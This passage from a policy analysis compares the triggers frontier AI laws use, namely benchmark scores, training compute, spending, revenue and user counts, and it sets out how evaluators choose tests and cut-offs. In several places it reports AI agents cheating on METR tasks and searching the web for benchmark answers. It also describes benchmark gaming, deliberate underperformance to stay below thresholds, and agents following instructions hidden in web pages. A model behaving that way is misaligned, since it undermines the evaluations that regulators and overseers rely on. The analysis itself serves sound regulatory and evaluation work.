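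Someone also has to decide which runs count as cheating. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them. It believes the wording of the task and the prompt can change how often a model cheats. A law could fix the wording and define cheating in advance, but the definition would have to cover tricks no model had tried yet. The evaluator would also need more independence than METR had in this case. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, though METR reports that their review didn't change its conclusions.

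### Faults in the tests

Some agent benchmarks mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check whether an agent has fixed each of 500 software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these bugs, which models often failed to fix, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct fixes.

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick. Even 16% is well over twice the error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU. If no ordinary correct repair passes the tests for those 82 problems, an agent that hasn't memorised the repairs that do pass can't score much above 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 81%, was already close to that limit. A much higher score could mean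 that a model had memorised those repairs, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. Both figures come from OpenAI, which competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, so a regulator would want an independent audit before relying on either.

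Faults like these led Zhu and colleagues to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. It is for checking whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the score correctly records success. τ-bench failed the second check. Some of its customer-service tasks had no permissible solution, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing passed. Zhu and colleagues found that problems in agent benchmarks could distort results by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of computer security exercises, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

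Errors in MMLU are easier to find and fix than errors in agent benchmarks. An expert can read a question and see that the answer key is wrong, and removing the question leaves the rest of the exam intact. To find a fault in an agent task, somebody usually has to work through the task, read the test programs and think of correct solutions that the programs would reject. This difficulty is a serious drawback for a regulator who has to defend the test in court.

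### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the rules by acting. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. On its launch page for the model, OpenAI quotes the Foundation's Greg Kamradt as calling GPT-6 Astra the best model they had ever tested.

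A law with a threshold of 80% would cover GPT-6 Astra under one of these scores and exempt it under the other. The standard scaffold, like the simple one proposed for the EU's tests, suits comparisons between companies, while the higher score is more relevant to danger. But if the law uses the best scaffold available, a model's legal status can change whenever somebody writes a better one. A developer could test its model before release, get a score of 70%, and learn a month later that someone else's scaffold had raised the score to 85%.

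Lawmakers could add a margin. For example, if they are worried about models that could reach 80% with a better scaffold, they could set the threshold at 60% on the standard one. But they would have to guess the size of the margin. On ARC-AGI-3 the gap was 37 points for one model, and there is no reason to expect the same gap for others.

Kapoor and colleagues have tried to make such comparisons more orderly with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different models and scaffolds on the same infrastructure and reports cost along with accuracy. In 2025 they described 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or an average of about $500 for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in a majority of their comparisons, so a regulator can't assume that the most expensive setting brings out the most ability. They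 also found from the logs that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task, which the scores alone would not have shown.

The cost per run is low because the tasks of 2025 were fairly short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, six attempts at each of METR's 31 longest tasks would cost about $31,000 per model. That is affordable for a regulator testing a few leading models, since developers spend vastly more on training them, but far too much for one testing thousands of fine-tuned versions.

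### Tests built on paid work

METR has listed several ways its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Software has to be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and few punish a single mistake. The last difference matters for security, because a real attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access for good. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin builds a critique on this list. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or cause disasters.

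That conclusion is too strong, since a model that completes a 12-hour programming task has shown some ability. But there is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from two AI companies to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch AI's index were 33 and 41 times as long.

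Part of this difference comes from who the agents are compared with. METR's contractors don't know the software they work on, whereas a company's own staff do and can finish the same job much faster. Naam mentions estimates that this could explain a factor of up to ten. Even then, the benchmark figures would be three or four times too long.

OpenAI's figures also vary greatly with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models. A test with equal numbers of these two jobs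 would give a score of 52%, and one with four monitoring jobs for every coding job would give 68%. Whoever chooses the mix of tasks therefore strongly influences which models cross a threshold.

Other benchmarks are based on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, drawing on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's output with a human's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

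GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in autumn 2025. The best model on GDPval matched or beat the human's work in nearly half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. GDPval's tasks come with the necessary material and a clear description of the product. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are usually longer, and many involve design work and unusual file types. Newer models are much better, so neither figure shows what agents can do in late 2026. But the difference between the results shows that "performance at paid work" would be much too vague a phrase for a law.

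The latest results come mostly from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI has an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check a result on an internal test, and a regulator could hardly base a legal duty on one.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which another model was used as a fallback. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, so excluding them could shift Fable's score by a few points. A law would need a rule for such cases. If customers also get the fallback, it could reasonably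 count as part of the product.

Hong judged six models against Epoch AI's standard for an employee, using tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and all six fell short. This is useful evidence about whether an organisation could replace its staff, but much less useful for deciding which models are dangerous. A model that falls short as an employee can still be good at breaking into networks. Breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks more than office work does, because the agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded and doesn't have to satisfy a client. The tidiness of METR's tasks is therefore a smaller defect for a law about cyber attacks than for a forecast about jobs.

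### Exams and agent tests compared

| | Knowledge benchmarks | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Weak for harm by agents, better for dangerous knowledge | Good for work that resembles the tasks, uncertain beyond it |
| Cost | Low enough to test many models | About 1,000 runs and one to two weeks or more for METR's tasks |
| Repeatability | Good if the law prescribes the prompt and scoring | Poor unless the law also prescribes the scaffold, the budget and the treatment of cheating |
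| Resistance to gaming | Poor, since practice and leaked questions raise scores | Mixed, since agents have to do the work but can exploit the scoring |
| Useful life | Nearly four years for MMLU | Just over three months before METR's newer set of tasks reached its ceiling |

Agent benchmarks are still subject to Goodhart's law. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could increase its model's time horizon by buying training data that resembles METR's tasks. When it was published, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could raise the estimated horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were security exercises and machine-learning problems, which AI companies already wanted their models to master. The small number of tasks would also help a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold, because its model would only have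 to fail a few long tasks, and those failures would be hard to distinguish from bad luck.

Agent benchmarks are still considerably more relevant than MMLU. If an agent takes over a test network, officials have a record of it doing so and don't have to infer the danger from questions about law and nutrition. But they lose legal certainty. A developer who runs MMLU in a prescribed format can predict the official score closely, whereas two careful testers using METR's tasks could get estimates of 11 hours and 71 hours from the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending only on how they treated the model's cheating.

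Agent benchmarks are better for showing that a model needs safeguards than for showing that it can do without them. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task with that scaffold, which the developer can hardly dispute, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or stopped too early.

Lawmakers could regain much of the certainty by setting the threshold well below the ceiling. METR can measure a two-hour horizon far better than a 16-hour one because it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than two hours. But GPT-5 had passed two hours by August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A two-hour threshold would now cover many models that officials no longer worry about, the same complaint critics made about a threshold of 70% on MMLU.

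## Should the trigger be compute, spending or number of users instead?

A developer planning next year's model can't run a benchmark on it yet, but can already estimate how many operations the training will take. A common rule of thumb is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. Before buying any computing time, the developer knows that the model will be above the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations and below California's line of 10²⁶.

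This is a large part of why legislators have mostly preferred inputs over scores. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several other reasons in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Training a leading model requires a great deal of computation, and models trained with more of it generally perform better. The amount of computation is an objective number that doesn't change with the prompt or the scaffold. Leading models cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

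Others can only partly verify compute after training, though Pistillo and colleagues also count verifiability among its advantages. Whoever runs the data centre can record how much computing time a customer used, but nobody can work out the total from the finished model. By contrast, anyone with access to the model can rerun MMLU. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5.4 Pro, which led Epoch AI's index that spring, was not among them. It may have taken less computation, or outsiders may have known too little to estimate it. A regulator would need the developer's records to find out.

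### The lines now in law

| Law | Line | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, for a presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can designate smaller models | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
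| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the states kept the number, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would use it too. A new executive order in June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government access to models before release.

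One federal rule with compute thresholds remains. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a Treasury rule on US investment in Chinese AI companies, which bans certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and requires investors to report others above 10²³. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as genomes, the ban starts at 10²⁴. Biden's order also had a lower threshold for such models, but the state laws do not. A lower threshold is a sensible way to reduce false negatives here, because a specialised model may be dangerous after much less training than a general one.

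California's compute threshold counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text of the law in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and which levels of ability they treat as thresholds. The law therefore uses compute to determine which developers it covers, while the companies' own tests inform the safeguards.

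The definition also addresses a complaint from the 2023 debate, because a developer counts only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's enormous model therefore seems to be exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York leaves out companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

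Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original RAISE Act identified large developers by their spending on computing, and that the legislature later replaced this test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois followed, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois "materially identical". Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted version, has the audits starting in 2028.

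### What training compute misses

Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold out of date, as a critic of the Center for AI Policy's plan pointed out in 2023. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below even the EU's threshold in a little over four years.

There is some evidence of large efficiency gains. By the rule of thumb, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini took about one-eighteenth as many operations per token as Llama 2, which it beat on MMLU. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Exam scores probably exaggerate such gains, though, because newer models have been trained more on multiple-choice questions.

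In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a fixed threshold will also cover too many models. The strongest models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold lawmakers set today, and so will many ordinary ones. Officials with few technical staff would then spend time on models nobody worries about.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The state laws count the operations that go into the small model, and their definitions don't mention those that went into the larger one. New York's original act did cover distilled models with a computing cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety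 and Education Act*. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a small company that distilled somebody else's model for $6 million would have been exempt. The legislature has since removed the clause on distilled models. CSIS doubts that the clause would have solved the problem, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

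The objection about running time is probably the most serious one for agents. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention Microsoft research that put a smaller version, o1-mini, at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be mistaken. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, eleven times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model above. Within months, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. It also came first among the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues ranked, so their benchmark formula would have covered one of the strongest models of early 2025, which the 10²⁶ threshold would very likely have missed.

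*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. Neither do the definitions in the three state laws. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they fit the results on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview kept improving with more tokens.

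Adding running time to the trigger would be difficult. The customer usually decides how long an agent works, and anyone can run an open model for as long as they can pay for the electricity. The same model would therefore be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the related problem that hundreds of small models working together as agents may be more dangerous than one large model that took more computation to train.

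Even the training total can be hard to determine. Training after the initial phase once took about 1% of a model's training computation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10–20% for newer models. If the initial phase takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁵ if later training takes 1% of it and 1.125 × 10²⁶ if later training takes 20%. The state laws count these later phases, but they don't specify whether a developer must include failed runs or the computation used to generate artificial training text, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to leave them out.

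### Compute as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is not a precise measure of harm. Like Heim and Koessler, they want to use it as an initial filter, with a procedure for updating the threshold. Such a filter is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless, because covering a harmless model only requires a report or an evaluation.

A filter is a poor answer to the objections about distillation and running time, because those concern dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter excludes before anyone examines them. Governor Newsom made the same point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

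A filter therefore needs another way to cover models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models. California considered a weaker measure. According to CSIS, a draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose legislation if smaller developers became dangerous, but the final law omits this requirement. It states only that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

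### The California Report's comparison

The fullest comparison of triggers is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. The report distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on cost (such as training compute), on the model's test results, and on the model's impact (such as its number of users).

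They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. If it is to spare start-ups, a limit on staff or revenue makes sense. If it is to prevent misuse of a particular ability, the trigger should be a test of that ability, such as a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities. They compare such tests with the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million. A lead test measures the harmful substance itself. A good test of finding vulnerabilities comes fairly close to measuring the harmful ability directly, but a general exam doesn't.

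Lawmakers should then consider three practical matters: how early the developer can know the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues use earlier AI policy in New York as a warning about the last of these. If companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, it may have little effect, because many will decide that it doesn't. Applied to the main candidates, these considerations give roughly the following picture:

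| Trigger | When the developer knows | Ease of measurement | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Standard methods, with disputes over what counts | Possible with data-centre records |
| Spending on AI research | When it sets its budget | Needs accounting rules | Possible with an audit |
| Revenue | At the end of the previous year | Easy | Possible with audited accounts |
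| Score on a general exam | After training | Easy if the law prescribes the procedure | Possible with access to the model |
| Test of a dangerous ability | After training | Hard, with little agreement on methods | Possible with access and skilled testers |
| Number of users | After release | Needs a definition of a user | Difficult, especially for open models |

Although training compute does well here, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone. They also note that text, image and other models take vastly different amounts of computation. Compute has limited value for predicting risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or what people do with it. The working group thinks compute may work best as an initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. The group finds risk evaluations and observed impact more promising for safety policy, but doubts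 that there is enough agreement yet on which evaluations to trust.

California's legislature adopted the practical part of this advice almost directly. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can know their status before training, how complicated that status is to determine, and whether others can verify it. An MMLU threshold would fail the first of these criteria.

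### Spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, though they don't insist on that figure. Bleys proposed a similar threshold in 2023, at $100 million in computing budget, but argued for it less fully.

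The argument is that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a research secret that a hostile government could use, or hire somebody who sabotages its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products change so quickly that American regulators often supervise the whole firm, whereas drugs change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

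Regulating the whole company can also cover its small models. SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company subject to the law because of one huge model could still leave a distilled agent out of its framework. A law that applied to all of a company's AI research could require the company to disclose dangerous abilities in any of its models.

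Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because a developer would then have a reason not to look for them. A spending trigger avoids this problem, since the law applies whatever the developer finds. This is an advantage over MMLU and agent benchmarks, where a developer can avoid coverage by the law with a low score.

A company might try to stay below the $1 billion trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit that a spending trigger won't be enough if many small developers can build cheap but dangerous models, and that they don't have "any very good answer" to what should supplement it.

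Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a reason to be wary of ordinary measures of company size, because a fairly small company can build a very influential model. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount, since it excludes a supermarket chain that is only trying out a chatbot. But a frugal developer might still stay below a $1 billion threshold. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, sets much lower thresholds of $5 million in computing costs for a single model and $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill is aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. Lower thresholds cover more low-spending developers, but also more start-ups.

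Revenue is simpler than research spending because it appears in every company's accounts, but it has even less to do with danger. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale has no revenue, so in California it would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the best in the world. The states also require 10²⁶ operations, so a large company with an ordinary model isn't covered. Revenue then only determines how much the law requires of a developer, and it is quite reasonable for that purpose.

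### Number of users

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers the model's impact on the EU market, among other criteria. It can judge that impact by whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, or by the number of registered end users. The EU already uses a similar trigger for online platforms, which face stricter rules once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

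A popular model can do widespread harm without being especially capable, and compute, spending and exam scores are poor guides to this risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the same model, a single vulnerability to such attacks could disrupt systems across the economy.

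User numbers come too late for rules about training or testing before release, because a model has no users until it is released. Users are also hard to count. A registered business user may be a single consultant or an app with 50 million customers. The developer of an open model often has no way to know who runs it. Download counts are a poor substitute, since some people who download a model may never open it, while others may use it to build services for thousands of people.

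### Three models compared

The first of three hypothetical models is an excellent agent that a small company distilled from a leading model. The second came from a huge training run that went badly. The third is an ordinary chatbot that became very popular.

| | Distilled agent | Large weak model | Popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Developer's yearly spending on AI research | $40 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
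| Developer's yearly revenue | $20 million | $2 billion | $900 million |
| Total users | 50,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Registered business users in the EU | 300 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Score on MMLU | 85% | 78% | 82% |
| Break-ins on a test network | 6 of 10 attempts | None | None |

The next table gives the result for each trigger taken alone:

| Trigger | Distilled agent | Large weak model | Popular chatbot |
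|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁶ operations (three states) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $1 billion in AI research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10,000 business users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 70% on MMLU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Break-in on a test network | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

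The distilled agent is the most dangerous of the three if a criminal uses it, but none of the triggers based on compute, spending or number of users covers it. The MMLU threshold covers it only because it covers all three. The network test is the only trigger that covers the agent and not the other two.

If a large laboratory had made the distilled agent, the spending trigger would then cover the laboratory and, through it, the agent. The state laws would also cover the laboratory if it had trained another model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of their duties would apply to that model, not the agent.

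Which models a law covers depends on how it combines its triggers. If a model only has to meet one of three conditions (10²⁶ operations, 10,000 business users or a successful break-in), the law covers all three models. The large weak model is then a false positive, but this does little harm if the duty is to publish a report. If a model has to meet all three conditions, the law covers none of the three models. The states require both compute and revenue for their heavier duties, which keeps the burden on small companies low but makes the laws more likely to miss an unusual model.

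Under the combined law, the regulator would still have to find the distilled agent, because nobody can run a network test on every small model that appears. Officials would have to rely on incident reports, outside researchers or the company's own advertising to learn which models to test. The EU's scientific panel can alert officials to such a model, but only after someone has noticed it.

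## How should an evaluation target be chosen for a given policy decision?

In the comparison of three hypothetical models, only the break-in test covered the dangerous agent and spared the other two. It measured the ability that lawmakers were worried about, while the other triggers measured something easier. Officials can arrive at such a test by starting from the decision they have to make and working back to the measurement. That means answering five questions in order:

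1. What harm should the decision prevent?
2. Which ability or conduct of a model would lead to that harm?
3. What evidence would reveal it?
4. What will officials do if they find it?
5. What does each kind of mistake cost?

The Center for AI Policy answered the third and fourth questions by proposing to require a licence for models that scored above 70% on MMLU. It had no good answer to the second, so critics could always point to harmless models above that line.

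### Restricting access because of cyber abilities

One example is the decision to restrict access to a model because of what it can do in a cyber attack. The harm might be a criminal group breaking into many well-defended organisations at once, such as hospitals and electricity companies. The ability that would enable this is finding unreported flaws and turning them into working attacks without an expert directing each step. Skilled attackers can already find and exploit such flaws by hand, but they are few and slow.

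An exam on computer security would reveal very little about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Exercises with known flaws reveal more, though the solutions may be in the model's training data. The best evidence comes from letting an agent attack up-to-date, well-protected software, or a test network with defenders, using a good scaffold and plenty of computing power. Testers should switch the safeguards off, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got around them. A separate test with the safeguards on can then measure how hard they are to get around.

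If the model has advanced cyber abilities, the developer limits them to vetted security teams and gives everyone else a version that refuses such requests. A false alarm deprives defenders of a useful tool and annoys customers. If the developer misses a real danger, criminals get the tool, and nobody can take back the weights if they have been released.

Other dangers need different tests. In biology, the most direct evidence comes from comparing how far beginners get with and without the model, as the randomised trial of 2025 did. To find out whether an agent exceeds its permissions, testers have to watch it perform many realistic tasks. If it does, the right response may be closer monitoring instead of restricted access.

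### How the best cut-off moves

Suppose that testers give each of 100 models ten attempts to break into a defended test network. Twenty of the models would be dangerous in the hands of criminals and 80 would not. These are the invented results:

| Successes in ten attempts | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 18 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5–6 | 3 | 5 |
| 7–10 | 1 | 8 |

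To choose a cut-off, officials have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed danger. Counting each false alarm as a cost of 1, the next table gives the total cost of four possible cut-offs when a missed danger costs 1, 5 or 20:

| Restrict models with at least | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
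|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 30 | 1 | 31 | 35 | **50** |
| 3 successes | 12 | 3 | 15 | **27** | 72 |
| 5 successes | 4 | 7 | **11** | 39 | 144 |
| 7 successes | 1 | 12 | 13 | 61 | 241 |

The test and the models are the same in every column, but the best cut-off falls from five successes to three and then to one as a missed danger does more harm.

A short formula gives the same answer. If a model has a probability p of being dangerous, restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × k, where k is the cost of a miss. Restricting is therefore better when:

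> p > 1 / (1 + k)

If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is five times as bad as restricting a safe one (k = 5), officials should restrict any model with more than a 17% chance of being dangerous. Four of the twelve models with three or four successes are dangerous (33%), so officials should restrict that group. Only two of the twenty models with one or two successes are dangerous (10%), so officials should leave that group unrestricted. If k is 20, the threshold falls to about 5%, and officials should restrict the second group too.

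If a miss does more harm than 50 false alarms, restricting all 100 models does the least harm overall, even though 51 of them never succeeded. The test then doesn't affect the decision. Officials could look for a test that separates the groups better, or for a milder restriction. Because k compares the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm, anything that makes false alarms less harmful justifies a lower cut-off. A rule that removes only the advanced cyber functions can apply after one success, while a ban on releasing the model would need much stronger evidence.

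Nobody knows the true value of k, and people will disagree about it, but the calculation at least separates that disagreement from arguments about the test. A better exam would not have settled the dispute between Larsen, who accepted many false alarms because he feared a catastrophe, and his critics, who were thinking of thousands of developers waiting for permission.

### A cheap screen before the expensive tests

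Testing whether a model can break into a defended network costs too much to do for every model. Evaluators usually screen all models with cheap tests and run the expensive ones only on the models that the screen flags. Suppose there are 100 models, the screen costs $1,000 per model, and full testing in every risk area costs $200,000 per model. Testing every model fully would cost $20 million. If the screen flags 40 models, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones, the total falls to $8.1 million.

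The screen saves $11.9 million but misses one of the 20 dangerous models, which nobody examines further. If the later tests detect 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, the two stages together find 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, which is 17 of the 20. The screen should therefore flag models readily, even if it sends many harmless ones on to the next stage.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes such a design for the EU, with one trigger based on general capability and another based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for particular kinds of harm. Vanschoren wrote it as an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre. He also helped devise the formula for high-impact capabilities in the same collection, but he doesn't think that formula is enough, because high capability is not the same as high risk.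 A model can fall short of the frontier on general tests and still give effective help with a cyber attack.

The first tier tests every general-purpose model with low-cost capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as chats with simulated users. Models that fall below a minimum level of capability and show no warning signs need no further testing, unless they are for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. The second tier consists of more rigorous tests in each risk area, designed with specialists such as biologists and security experts. Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models in expected and unexpected ways, since a fixed set of questions can't cover everything.

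The first tier's quick tests cover manipulation and loss of control but not cyber attacks or weapons. A small model that specialised in break-ins and was mediocre at everything else could therefore avoid further evaluation if its developer did not disclose the intended use. Adding a short hacking exercise to the first tier would close much of this gap with little extra effort.

Safety benchmarks also have weaknesses. Vanschoren considers them quite mature for cyber security but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. A survey he cites found 144 sets of safety tests, many very narrow and many with questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some prompts private to prevent gaming. Many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

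A model fails a refusal test when it answers a request it should have refused, which is different from being able to do harm. A weak chatbot that answers a question about nerve agents with confident nonsense fails the test without helping anybody. A strong model that refuses will pass, even though someone who removes its safeguards can use its full abilities. Ability should count for much more than refusals when judging an open model, because anyone can remove its safeguards with some fine-tuning. Both matter for a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

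### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply, but following it isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has met its obligations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter on systemic risk assumed that the chapter would apply to only five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of it, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

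A company that signs the Code must look for any systemic risks its model could pose, and must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

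For each of these, the company defines measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Before release, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because the tests may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may improve later, and attackers may get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't say where the tiers should begin, so two companies could set quite different thresholds for cyber attacks. The developer therefore makes the most important choice in the procedure, though it must justify that choice to the EU's AI Office.

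The rules for the tests are more specific. The company may use question sets, benchmarks, attacks by experts, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, but it must also do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could achieve and the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. This is a stricter standard than the simple scaffold in the Joint Research Centre's proposal. The company must also test whether its safeguards withstand attack.

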